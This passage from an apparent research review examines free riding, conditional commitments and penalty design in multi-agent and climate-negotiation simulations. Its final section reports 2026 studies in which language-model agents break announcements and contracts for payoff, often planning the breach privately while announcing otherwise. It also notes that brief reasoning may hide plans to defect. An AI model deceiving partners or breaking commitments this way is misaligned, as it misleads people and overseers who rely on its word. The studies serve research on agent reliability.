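With three agents, the prediction depends on what agents do when they would get the same payoff with or without an agreement. If one agent withdrew, the two remaining contributors would each get exactly 0, the same as without an agreement, so the withdrawal would succeed if they accepted anyway. They may have learned to refuse because, early in training, agents still contributed some of the time without an agreement, which made having no agreement worth more than 0.

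### Free riding or incomplete learning

The agents might instead have fallen short because they had not finished learning. The same may have happened with a related mechanism, in which countries make binding offers to cut emissions if others do. Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 2)*, tested it with reinforcement learning in a simple two-player game. The players' total payoff was 1.442 without negotiation and could have reached 1.496, but the trained agents got only about 1.47. The researchers suspect the learning algorithm, partly because a better offer brings a benefit only after the other players have learned to accept it.

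The DCL results for five agents suggest that one agent free rides while the other four contribute. If four agents contribute and 99.6% of votes succeed, welfare should be 1.992, close to the reported 1.989. If even one of the five runs had ended with everyone contributing, the average would have been about 2.1, with a spread much larger than 0.002. The agents also can't have been choosing at random. If each contributed 80% of the time, the average number of contributors would be four, but 26% of proposals would have fewer than four, and contributors would have reason to reject those.

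The result for ten agents is less clear. Seven contributors would give a welfare of 3.47 after allowing for failed votes, but the reported welfare corresponds to about 7.4 contributors per accepted plan, which would fit three runs with seven contributors and two with eight. An eighth contributor could raise its payoff from 0.2 to 1.05 by withdrawing, so learning may well have been incomplete, but in a way that increased welfare. Longer training would help to separate the explanations, since welfare should fall towards 3.5 if free riding is responsible and rise towards 5 if incomplete learning is.

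A sharper test would keep ten agents and raise the benefit factor to 3. With four contributors, each would then get 0.2, and with three, each would get −0.1, so the free-riding account predicts four contributors and welfare of 8 out of a possible 20. If slow learning were the problem, a higher factor should lead to more contributors, because the net cost of contributing falls from 0.85 to 0.7. Zhu and colleagues have released their code, so this experiment would be fairly easy to run. It should also record who contributes, to check the assumption that contributions are 0 or 1.

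### Why larger gains can mean fewer contributors

The same calculation for ten agents at several benefit factors gives a discouraging pattern.

| Benefit factor | Smallest profitable group | Welfare | Maximum welfare | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 | 3.5 | 5 | 70% |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 40% |
| 5 | 3 | 12 | 40 | 30% |

As contributions become more valuable, fewer agents are needed to make an agreement worthwhile, so more can free ride.

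Economists know this pattern from environmental treaties. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two models to study agreements that no third party can enforce, and both indicate that such agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource. Kolstad (2011), in *Public Goods Agreements with Other-Regarding Preferences*, summarises why. An agreement holds together because it would collapse if any member left, so a stable agreement has only as many members as it needs. In the linear version of the problem, that number is 1 divided by the marginal per capita return (what a contributor gets back from each unit it contributes), rounded up. With ten agents and a factor of 1.5, the return is 0.15 and 1/0.15 is about 6.7, so a stable agreement has seven members.

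The outcome can be worse if members can adjust how much they contribute. Kolstad reports Barrett's result that when benefits are linear and costs rise with the square of the contribution, no stable agreement has more than three members. Suppose there are ten agents, and each agent's payoff is the total of all contributions minus half the square of its own. An agent acting alone contributes 1, and a group of k agents does best if each member contributes k. In a group of four, each member gets 14. If one leaves, the other three reduce their contributions from 4 to 3, and the one that left gets 15.5. In a group of three, a member gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves. An agreement among three agents raises the total payoff from 95 to 143, while full cooperation would raise it to 500.

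Making agents care about one another doesn't necessarily help. Kolstad finds that such preferences make individuals more willing to contribute on their own but reduce the size of a stable group. In the game with ten agents and a factor of 1.5, suppose that an agent's reward is half its own payoff and half the group's average. Contributors would then accept a plan with only six contributors, because each would lose 0.1 personally but the group average would rise by 0.3. The seventh contributor could therefore withdraw while the other six kept contributing, and welfare would fall from 3.5 to 3.0. Agents would contribute regardless of what the others did only if the group average made up more than 94% of their reward.

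### Voluntary participation and the Coase theorem

According to the Coase theorem, voluntary agreements lead to efficient outcomes if people can enforce them at no cost. Automatic execution provides such enforcement, yet the larger groups fell well short of the maximum. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that earlier work overlooked that participation is also voluntary. People first decide separately whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain. In their public goods model, the outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs can upset the efficient equilibrium.

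DCL agents cannot stay out of the vote, but each can leave itself out of the plan by proposing to contribute nothing, which has much the same effect. The results also fit those of Paltseva and Ellingsen, who find in *Confining the Coase Theorem* that bargaining is efficient with two players. When there are more than two and participation is voluntary, they find that in some situations every consistent equilibrium is inefficient, because some players abstain to benefit from the others' agreement.

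Agents also have to work out which of them will contribute. In one equilibrium of Dixit and Olson's model, players decide at random whether to take part. *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies* (Healy, 2007) notes that the chance of an efficient outcome in this equilibrium falls as the group grows. For example, in the game with a factor of 1.5, suppose all agents join with the same probability, and those who join contribute only if enough have joined for them to profit. With five agents, the equilibrium probability of joining is 53%, and enough agents join 23% of the time. With ten, the probability is 12%, and enough join fewer than 3 times in 100,000.

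The trained agents evidently avoided this outcome, since they almost always agreed. They faced the same partners throughout training, so some could settle into contributing and others into free riding. Agents that meet only once, or whose partners keep changing, could not rely on such settled roles.

*Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (Hong and Lim, 2016) tested Dixit and Olson's game in a laboratory and found that outcomes were less than fully efficient, but closer to efficient than the theory predicts. *Voluntary participation in a negotiation on providing public goods and renegotiation* (Hirai and Shinohara, 2024) shows that many players may take part if the participants can later renegotiate with those who stayed out.

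### All-or-nothing clauses

A simple remedy is a rule that no plan takes effect unless all ten agents contribute. An agent that withdraws then gets 0 instead of 0.5, so it has no reason to free ride.

The rule is hard to make credible. If nine agents merely announce that they will reject any plan to which the tenth does not contribute, the tenth can still withdraw, because the others would get 0.35 each by going ahead without it and nothing by refusing. The rule works only if the environment enforces it and the nine cannot make a smaller agreement afterwards.

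Countries have no environment that can enforce an agreement for them. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance, and warns that trade restrictions powerful enough to do so may not be credible. The designer of a multi-agent system is better placed to enforce both, at least if the agents cannot leave for a system with easier terms.

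The rule also lets any one agent block the agreement, deliberately or by mistake. Requiring ten contributors instead of nine raises a successful plan's welfare from 4.5 to 5, but adds one more agent that could fail to contribute. If contributors fail independently and a failed plan yields nothing, requiring the tenth is worthwhile only if each fails less than 10% of the time.

Agents that are still learning will fail to agree unanimously far more often. If ten agents choose at random whether to propose contributing, all ten do so only once in 1,024 steps on average, but at least seven do so in 17% of steps. A designer could therefore start by requiring seven contributors and raise the number as the agents learn. The designer needs more care when agents have unequal costs, because an agent that would lose by contributing will reject every plan the rule allows.

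### Conditional contributions

Agents can also make their own promises conditional. *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (2025) analyses the mechanism that Heitzig and colleagues tested. Each player submits a function that gives the most it will contribute for each combination of the others' contributions. The function must never decrease when the others contribute more. The largest contributions consistent with all the functions then become binding.

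These two requirements solve the problems with conditional promises described earlier. A player cannot promise to do the opposite of its partner, because its function would then decrease as the partner's contribution rises. If two players promise to match each other, the mechanism selects mutual cooperation rather than mutual defection, because it picks the largest contributions consistent with their promises.

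Heitzig and colleagues give an example with four countries. Country A passes a law offering to cut 1 gigatonne of carbon for every 2 that the world cuts, up to 10 gigatonnes a year. B, C and D each offer to cut 8 if the world cuts at least 30. Cuts of 10, 8, 8 and 8 total 34, which satisfies every condition, so all four offers become binding without a treaty.

In the public goods game with ten agents, each agent can promise to contribute if all nine others do, and otherwise to contribute nothing. If one withdraws, the other nine contribute nothing. This threat is credible, unlike a threat to vote against a plan, because the promises already bind the agents when the withdrawal takes effect. Full contribution is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

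However, so is every other outcome that leaves each player at least as well off as it would be without commitments. These outcomes include the plan with seven contributors and three free riders, and the one in which nobody contributes. Conditional promises make full contribution possible, but agents still have to find it among these other outcomes.

The 2025 paper shows that simple learning rules can lead to efficient outcomes. Players take turns looking at the others' offers, picking the outcome they like best, and making a counteroffer based on it. If they start from no offers and each is willing to contribute up to the point where it would be no better off than in its chosen outcome, they reach an efficient outcome in one round. If players hold something back, learning takes longer, but most of 100 simulated runs with three countries came close to an efficient outcome within 30 rounds.

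These players know their own payoffs and can work out their best counteroffer, whereas reinforcement learners must learn both by trial and error. This may be why Heitzig and colleagues' agents got only about halfway to the optimum. Evidence from people is more encouraging. In *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods*, Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues (2022) found that conditional commitments made through a mediator increased contributions.

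### Deviations by subgroups

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, but several agents might gain by changing theirs together. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no group of agents can change strategies together in a way that benefits all its members. Coalition-proof equilibrium is less demanding because it considers only joint deviations that would themselves survive further deviations within the group. For conditional contributions, the two standards are essentially equivalent.

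*Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* proves that the mechanism's strong equilibria produce exactly the outcomes in the core. An outcome is in the core if no group could make all its members better off by acting on its own while everyone else did what they would do without commitments. The core therefore excludes any outcome that could be improved for everyone, such as no contributions at all.

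The core does not exclude free riding. In the game with ten agents, the plan with seven contributors is in the core. The seven cannot get more than 0.05 each on their own. Any group that also includes a free rider would have to give that agent more than 1.05, which is impossible if it starts contributing, because it gives up 1 for each unit it contributes and gets back only 0.15. Full contribution is also in the core, since any nine agents acting alone would get at most 0.35 each on average instead of 0.5. An agreement that no subgroup would gain by leaving can therefore achieve only 70% of the possible welfare.

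In some games, the best outcome for the group is outside the core. In the paper's example, three countries differ in their costs of cutting emissions and in how much they suffer from climate change. The paper states that the cuts with the highest total welfare are outside the core but can still be a simple Nash equilibrium. With the printed numbers, however, the first country would get 0 from those cuts and 5.5 without any commitments, which by the paper's own theorem rules out a Nash equilibrium too. The other two countries would gain about 27 between them, enough to compensate the first, but the mechanism in this example has no payments.

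### Payments and compulsory participation

Payments could also get the free riders among the ten agents to contribute. If an eighth agent contributes, it loses 0.85, while each of the seven existing contributors gains 0.15, or 1.05 in total. If each of the seven paid it 0.13, everyone would be better off. But any six of them could pay it enough and still gain, so each has a reason to free ride on the others' payments.

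A single contract that covers everyone avoids this. It could fine any agent that does not contribute, and a fine above 0.85 would make contributing the best choice for every agent that signs. Whether agents sign depends on what happens if one refuses. If one refusal cancels the contract, an agent gets 0.5 by signing and 0 by refusing. If the other nine can go ahead without it, the agent gets 1.35 by refusing. The efficiency theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues relies on the rule that one refusal cancels the contract.

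Even without payments, letting one agent propose the whole plan would raise welfare from 3.5 to 4.5. The proposer would leave itself out and have the other nine contribute, and they would accept because they get 0.35 each. The burden would even out over time if the agents took turns proposing.

More drastic remedies make participation less voluntary. Dixit and Olson outline a form of coercion that restores efficiency, and Paltseva and Ellingsen find that agents who do not own all their actions cannot free ride on others' agreements. The designer of an artificial environment may be able to arrange this, for example by requiring agents to contribute as a condition of entry. But agents compelled to take part can no longer protect themselves by refusing, so the designer has to make sure the terms are worth accepting.

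## Setting the penalty for breaking a commitment

When the environment does not carry out a plan automatically, agents can accept the plan and then break it. The plan holds only if the penalty is large enough to deter them from defecting, but if the penalty is too large, they may stop making promises at all.

### The deterrence condition

A penalty deters an agent if the agent expects to lose more by breaking the agreement than it gains. With a penalty of F and a probability d that someone detects the breach, the condition is

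d × F > gain from breaking.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains 1 by breaking an agreement to cooperate, whatever its partner does. The penalty must therefore exceed 1 if detection is certain, 2 if the odds are even, and 10 if the chance is one in ten. (Payments between agents can change incentives in the same way without any breach.)

Raising the penalty usually takes fewer resources than improving detection, but an agent with only 5 to lose cannot pay a penalty of 10. Asking for a deposit before the plan takes effect shows whether an agent can pay and stops it from avoiding the penalty by leaving the system.

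*Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* describes enforcement as a strategy for preventing breaches, of which punishment is only one part. If the strategy works, agents are rarely penalized. But agents that never promise anything aren't penalized either, so a lack of penalties does not show that the agreements are useful.

### A climate simulation with four penalty levels

Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, tested how agents respond to different penalties. Four identical agents, each representing a country or region, play through 70 policy years, from 2016 to 2085. Each year has three stages:

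1. Each agent makes an offer to each of the others, promising a level of effort and requesting one in return. The levels are 0, 0.5 and 1.
2. Each agent accepts or rejects the offers it has received.
3. Each agent decides how much to cut emissions through energy, methane and land use, and how much to invest in protection against climate damage.

The agreements cover only methane. If an agent is bound by several, it must meet the most demanding one. Every shortfall, however small, is detected and incurs a fixed penalty. An agent's reward is minus the sum of its climate damage, policy costs and penalties, so values closer to zero are better. The agents learn independently with proximal policy optimization.

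The table shows the ranges over three training runs per setting, with medium climate damage. Collective reward excludes the penalties, and accepted effort is the average level each agent agreed to.

| Penalty | Collective reward | Peak warming (°C) | Broken commitments | Accepted effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.50 to −88.15 | 1.539 to 1.560 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | 1.470 to 1.483 | 5 to 15 of 69 | 0.11 to 0.68 |
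| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | 1.467 to 1.473 | None | 0.19 to 0.83 |
| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | 1.467 to 1.476 | None | 0.00 to 0.32 |

Without a penalty, the agents did worse than a fixed policy of equal effort, which gives a collective reward of −87.12. Equal effort is hard to sustain because agents can gain by free riding. An agent that does about a third less than the others gains 0.09 over the 70 years, while each of the others loses 0.09. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues found the same incentive at low and high levels of climate damage.

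The low penalty raised the collective reward from about −89 to about −85.5, even though the agents broke some commitments. Their penalties totaled between 0.05 and 0.15, which suggests a penalty of about 0.01 per breach. At that rate, the penalties for breaking a commitment every year would total 0.7, far more than the 0.09 that the free rider gains. The comparison is rough, because the gain from breaking a methane commitment may vary from year to year. But some of the breaches may have been mistakes that longer training would remove.

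The medium penalty ended the breaches. With the high penalty, agents avoided ambitious promises and the collective reward fell. Peak warming was about the same as with the medium penalty, so the lower reward probably came from higher policy costs or poorly chosen investments in protection.

### What three runs can show

Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement learning is sensitive to its starting conditions and can settle on a poor policy without any warning sign. Three runs can therefore detect only large, consistent effects.

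The benefit of a moderate penalty is one such effect. All six runs with a low or medium penalty beat all three runs without one. If penalties made no difference, the chance of this happening would be 1 in 84.

The evidence that a high penalty does harm is weaker. The best high-penalty run falls within the range for the low penalty, and the worst falls within the range for no penalty. The published ranges do not show where the third run fell, so one bad run could account for most of the decline.

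Three runs also provide little evidence of how often agreements fail. Even if 60% of training runs with the medium penalty ended in breaches, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing none in three runs. The simulation uses identical agents, so it cannot show what happens when some have higher costs than others. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues present it as a proof of concept that supports only qualitative conclusions.

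### Why a high penalty can keep agents from agreeing

An agent that is certain to keep its promises has no reason to avoid a high penalty, because it will never incur one. A high penalty discourages agents from committing if they might break the commitment by accident.

Learning agents are unreliable at first. If the agents in the climate simulation began by choosing at random, each would break a commitment in about 53% of years, because it would usually be bound by at least one demanding promise. An agent could avoid the penalty by learning to keep its promises or to make none, and making none is probably easier to learn. This may explain the results with the high penalty, although the experiment does not test that explanation.

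The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how the problem grows with the penalty. Suppose that both agents keep their agreements with probability x, and that detection is certain. Accepting an agreement to cooperate then gives each agent x − 2 − (1 − x)F on average, while rejecting it gives −2. Accepting is better only if

x > F / (1 + F).

The agents have to keep 60% of their promises before agreements become worthwhile if the penalty is 1.5, and 90% if it is 9. A designer could therefore start with a penalty just above the gain from breaking a promise and raise it, if necessary, as the agents become more reliable. A designer could also train agents to keep randomly assigned commitments before letting them refuse any.

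Even well-trained agents may be unable to do their part if circumstances change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if an agent's partner always cooperates but the agent itself fails with probability r, incurring the penalty F each time, its average payoff is −1 + r − rF. It prefers this to the −2 from mutual defection only if F is below (1 + r)/r.

| Chance of failing | Largest penalty the agent would accept |
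|---|---|
| 1% | 101 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |

The partner gets −1 − 2r, so it gains from the agreement as long as the chance of failure is below 50%. A penalty of 11 would therefore exclude many agents that are worth having as partners. A penalty between 1 and 3 deters deliberate breaches without excluding any of these agents, if they care only about their average reward. Agents that dislike risk would drop out at lower penalties.

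Monitoring errors can drive even agents that always keep their promises away from an agreement. Suppose the monitor detects half of all breaches but also penalises 10% of agents that kept their promise. The penalty must now exceed 2.5 to deter breaches, because breaking a promise raises the chance of a penalty by only 40 percentage points. It must also stay below 10, or agents would do better without an agreement. If the monitor penalised 30% of agents that kept their promise, no penalty would satisfy both conditions.

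Paying the penalty to the partner helps, because agents that are equally likely to be penalised by mistake get back on average what they pay. But it also gives them a reason to make false accusations. (A later section discusses compensation in evolutionary models.)

High compliance is therefore weak evidence that a penalty is well chosen. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) similarly argue that countries often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the countries would have done anyway.

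### Forced compliance and weak penalties in RICE-N

Moll-Elsborg and colleagues based their negotiation stages on RICE-N, a more detailed simulation of the climate and the world economy. Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Global Climate Cooperation*, use it to study regions that trade, invest and negotiate over how much to cut emissions. Each step covers five years. They compare two protocols:

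- In **Bilateral Negotiation**, each region promises every other region a rate of emission cuts and requests a rate in return. It must then meet the highest rate in any agreement that applies to it.
- In **Basic Club**, regions form clubs with a common minimum rate. Members charge tariffs on goods from regions that cut less.

Zhang and colleagues report that, compared with no negotiation, both protocols significantly reduced warming, spread the cost of cutting emissions more evenly, and lowered production only slightly. Rawat reports that clubs enforced by tariffs sustained themselves in the settings tested, but Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the agents reached any particular equilibrium.

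An earlier version of RICE-N shows how the rules of a simulation can produce apparent cooperation. *AI4GCC* (Renting, Wozny and colleagues, 2023) points out that the environment blocked any action that would break an agreement. Because each region was also bound to the highest rate it had agreed to, emissions fell by a large amount even when regions behaved randomly. With 27 regions, about 54 promises and requests could apply to each one. If regions choose among ten rates at random and accept half of the offers, a region has about a 94% chance of being bound to the highest of the ten. Bilateral Negotiation performed better after one training episode than after extensive training.

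Renting and colleagues also found that a tariff reduced the importing region's consumption of foreign goods but left the targeted exporter's reward unchanged. A tariff therefore could not satisfy the deterrence condition, however high it was. When every region imposed the maximum tariff, rewards fell by 0.02% to 6.5%, and each region's loss came entirely from its own tariffs.

*AI4GCC* (Wozny, Renting and colleagues, 2023), a related competition entry, reports warming of 4.43°C without negotiation, 2.09°C with a binding Basic Club, and 3.20°C when club members could break their commitments. Allowing defection eliminated nearly half of the reduction in warming. The tariffs had no effect on the regions they targeted, so they are unlikely to explain the remaining reduction.

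Two of these critics, Wozny and Acar, co-wrote the 2025 version, which may or may not correct these problems. Designers can check for them in any similar system by comparing trained agents with random ones and by measuring how much a penalty lowers the targeted agent's reward.

### Letting agents leave for a set price

An agent sometimes does better by leaving an agreement than by keeping it. *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1996) proposes contracts that set a penalty for each party to leave. An agent that pays its penalty to the other party cancels the contract for both, without having to give a reason. The commitment grows stronger as the penalty rises, and a very high penalty makes it almost unbreakable.

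Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, give an example in which two agents can reach a deal only if they are allowed to leave it. A buyer needs a task done that a seller could do, and both may get other offers after they sign. The buyer's best alternative is equally likely to cost anything from 0 to 100, with an average of 50. The seller's best alternative is equally likely to pay anything from 0 to 110, with an average of 55. If neither could leave the contract, the buyer would pay at most 50 and the seller would accept no less than 55, so they could not agree.

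Now suppose that they set a price of 52.5 and let either leave by paying the other a penalty, 30 for the buyer and 20 for the seller. The seller decides first and leaves if it gets an offer above about 87. If the seller stays, the buyer leaves if it finds an alternative below 22.5. On average, the buyer pays about 45.8 instead of 50, and the seller earns about 61.7 instead of 55. Both gain because each can take an unusually good outside offer while compensating the other.

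Agents may still stay in a contract when leaving would be better. If the seller compared only its own options, it would leave for any offer above 72.5. Instead, it leaves only for an offer above 87, because the buyer might leave first, which would free the seller and earn it 30. Sandholm and Lesser show that contracts with exits can benefit both parties despite this reluctance.

### When exit is better than a strict bond

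Allowing exit is useful when new information can make another arrangement better for the parties as a whole. For the buyer and seller, the right exit prices make both better off than any strict contract if the buyer might find an alternative that costs less than the seller's average outside offer, or if the seller might get an offer above the average cost of the buyer's alternatives. If outside offers have known limits, allowing exit at well-chosen prices is never worse than a strict contract, because the parties can set the prices so high that nobody leaves.

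In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that breaks an agreement gains 1 and its partner loses 2, so the pair does better with a penalty that always prevents this. But suppose cooperating occasionally becomes much harder, so that breaking the agreement gains the agent 4. If the agent has to give its partner 2 whenever it breaks the agreement, it does so only on these occasions, which leaves the partner no worse off and the agent 2 better off. A penalty of 10 would make the agent keep its promise even then, and the pair would forgo that gain of 2.

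This suggests setting the penalty equal to the harm that leaving causes. In a larger group, it should cover the harm to every other member. When all ten agents contribute in the public goods game with a benefit factor of 1.5, an agent that stops gains 0.85 but reduces the others' combined payoff by 1.35. It should therefore pay the other nine a total of 1.35.

The penalty for leaving with notice should also be smaller than the penalty for breaking the agreement without notice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that gives notice lets its partner defect too, so the partner loses 1 instead of 2. The agent then gets −2 even before the penalty, compared with −1 for cooperating, so it has no reason to leave unless circumstances have changed. A designer could set the penalty at 1 for leaving with notice and 2 for breaking the agreement without it. If some breaches go undetected, the second penalty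 should be higher.

A contract could instead list the circumstances that release an agent from its commitment. This can work better if the parties can foresee and verify every relevant event, but the list may become very long. If only one agent can observe an event, that agent may lie about it. A fixed penalty avoids both problems because nobody has to list or verify the reasons for leaving.

Sandholm and Lesser recommend letting agents negotiate the exit penalties for each contract. They also suggest raising the penalties over time, so that agents can try out agreements cheaply at first but cannot keep leaving and signing them again. They prefer agents to decide in turn whether to leave, because this always gives a unique equilibrium, while simultaneous decisions can give several. Mitsubishi has used contracts of this kind in an electronic market for construction waste in Japan.

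The calculations in the example assume that both parties know how likely different outside offers are. Agents that are still learning may misjudge these probabilities and accept contracts that leave them worse off, so a designer should check the agents' estimates before relying on the prices they negotiate.

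## Whether language-model agents keep commitments they could break

Penalties matter less if agents keep their word without them. Agents trained only on reward have no reason to do so, but language models learn from human text, in which people often keep promises that nobody enforces. Several experiments from 2026 test what language models do when breaking an agreement would increase their payoff. In most of them, the model is instructed to maximise its own payoff, so the results show how models behave on behalf of a self-interested party, not how they behave by default.

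### Announcements that the models did not choose

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-off games with groups of three to five players. For example, in the diner's dilemma, the group splits a restaurant bill equally, so each diner pays only part of the extra cost of an expensive dish. In the prompt, the researchers told the model what it and the other players had publicly announced, and asked what it would actually do. Breaking an announcement carried no penalty, so the announcements were cheap talk.

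| Model | Announcements broken |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% |

The agents broke 56.6% of their announcements on average, less than an agent that ignored its own announcements would break. Because the experiment covers every possible announcement, such an agent would match its announcement only by chance. It would break 50% of announcements in the three games with two actions and 83% in the three games with six, or 66.7% on average if each game counts equally. GPT-5-mini broke 66.7% at every group size, and Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 came close, so their announcements seem to have had little influence on what they did. Only Qwen3-30B kept most of its announcements.

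An agent can also break an announcement without defecting. If it announces an expensive dish and then orders a cheap one, the others benefit. Shi and colleagues therefore sort the cases by who gains, assuming that the other players do what they announced. The table shows how often models broke an announcement in each way when the game allowed it.

| Effect of breaking the announcement | Rate when possible |
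|---|---|
| The agent gains and the group does not lose | 72.9% |
| The agent gains and the group loses | 38.4% |
| The agent does not gain but the group does | 27.7% |
| Neither gains | 19.3% |

Only breaking an announcement at the group's expense is defection, so 38.4% is a better measure of it than 56.6%.

These cases may not count as broken promises, because the models did not choose their announcements and no real partner relied on them. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices, and they argue that models that break assigned announcements would probably break their own too. But a model that chooses its announcement can choose one it is willing to keep. The experiment is informative about agents that take over a task after their operator or another agent has made promises on their behalf, which may well happen in real systems. It shows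 that telling a payoff-maximising model about an earlier announcement is usually not enough to make the model keep it.

The researchers also had GPT-5.1 read the explanations for 20,428 broken announcements. For most models, most explanations showed little or no awareness that the model had broken its announcement. This is weak evidence about what the models took into account, because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning.

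### Private plans and public announcements

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents, run on GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan for what it would do and say. The agents then made their announcements in turn, chose their actions, and rated how much they trusted one another.

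No model consistently kept or broke its announcements across the games. When all five agents used the same model, GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in the diner's dilemma but 15% in the weakest-link game. Llama's rate ranged from 10% to 99% across the games, and Claude's from 0% to 62%.

Claude's perfect record came in the weakest-link game, where an agent gains little by breaking its word. Each player earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own effort. If everyone announces the same effort, an agent that believes the others does best by keeping to it. Cheap talk can work in such a game because the announced plan is an equilibrium. A plan to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not an equilibrium, so Claude's record is weak evidence of how it would behave there.

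When agents broke their announcements, they had usually planned to. In the diner's dilemma and in a game about visiting a crowded bar, more than 96% of the announcements broken by GPT-5.2 and Llama already differed from the agent's private plan. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, where one player has to take a loss to spare the whole group a larger one. Only 4.5% of its broken announcements there were planned, so it mostly changed its choice after hearing the others.

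These plans contrast with the explanations in the one-off games, which seldom mentioned breaking an announcement. The studies used different models, but they also used different prompts. Asking an agent separately what it will do and what it will say encourages it to consider giving different answers. A designer who monitors agents' reasoning for signs of defection should therefore not assume that a brief explanation would reveal a plan to defect.

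### Honesty without cooperation

The rate of broken announcements is a poor measure of cooperation. In the diner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. Groups of Llama agents broke 98% of their announcements yet earned 2.99 each, because they announced expensive dishes and ordered cheap ones. GPT-5.2 agents broke nearly as many, but they announced cheap dishes and ordered expensive ones, and earned 2.00 each.

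Honesty can also improve while cooperation does not. When one Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents, both models began by announcing cheap dishes and ordering expensive ones about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they truthfully announced that they would order expensive dishes. As the agents learned to predict one another, their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, but they still earned 2.00 each. Tests of such systems therefore need to measure payoffs as well as how often agents keep their word.

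Llama did badly in mixed groups. A single Llama agent announcing first among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. If the majority always ordered the expensive dish, these payoffs imply that Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. Llama did worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. The gaps lasted all ten rounds. They were much smaller in the other games.

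Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments while the other two models treat them as cheap talk. This fits the mixed groups, where Llama tended to order cheap dishes when the majority announced that it would. It fits less well with the Llama-only groups, whose members announced expensive dishes but still ordered cheap ones. Llama may instead be more cooperative in general. In either case, a designer who combines models from different companies cannot assume that they all treat announcements the same way. Stating in every agent's prompt what an announcement commits it to would be a simple precaution, although Shi and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

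### Three yardsticks for keeping a contract

A contract tests commitment more strictly than an announcement does, because it sets out what each party owes the other. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContractSim, a test in which a customer and a caterer agree on a contract in ordinary language and carry it out over 11 weeks. The customer pays in odd-numbered weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers food in even-numbered weeks. In some versions, ingredient prices change, orders arrive incomplete and stock spoils. Nothing enforces the contract, and the parties cannot talk or renegotiate after signing it.

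The test compares language models with three computed strategies:

- A **rational complier** maximises its expected payoff while keeping the contract. It considers only strategies that have at least a 95% chance of satisfying the terms if its partner also complies.
- A **rational exploiter** makes the most profitable response to a rational complier and disregards the contract. In ContractSim, it never pays or never delivers.
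- A **rational conditional complier** keeps the contract until it sees its partner break it, and then stops cooperating.

The conditional complier resembles an agent that cooperates in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma until its partner defects. The table shows how well this strategy protects the complier. Payoffs are in dollars, and the customer's payoff includes its unspent budget and the value of the food.

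| Strategy | Payoff if the partner always complies | Payoff if the partner complies conditionally |
|---|---|---|
| Customer that complies conditionally | 344 | 344 |
| Customer that never pays | 265 | 200 |
| Caterer that complies conditionally | 50 | 49 |
| Caterer that never delivers | 145 | 56 |

A customer has no reason to withhold every payment, because the caterer needs the money for ingredients. A caterer that never delivers gains a great deal from a customer that keeps paying. A conditional customer stops paying after the first missed delivery, which removes most of that gain. But the caterer still keeps the first payment, which is slightly more than it would earn by delivering. A smaller first payment would remove the incentive not to deliver.

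### How often models broke contracts

Sajja and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, telling each to maximise its payoff. They generated 180 contracts themselves so that every model faced the same task. The prompt falsely said that the model had negotiated the contract, so these results share a limitation with those for assigned announcements.

The next table shows how often each model was the first to break a contract with a conditional complier. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the available reasoning to judge which breaches were deliberate.

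| Model and role | Contracts broken | Deliberate breaches | Payoff | Payoff of a conditional complier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, customer | 27% | 90% | 347 | 344 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, customer | 44% | 96% | 356 | 344 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, customer | 90% | 95% | 366 | 344 |
| Claude Opus 5, caterer | 42% | 89% | 54 | 49 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, caterer | 16% | 28% | 41 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, caterer | 29% | 50% | 55 | 49 |

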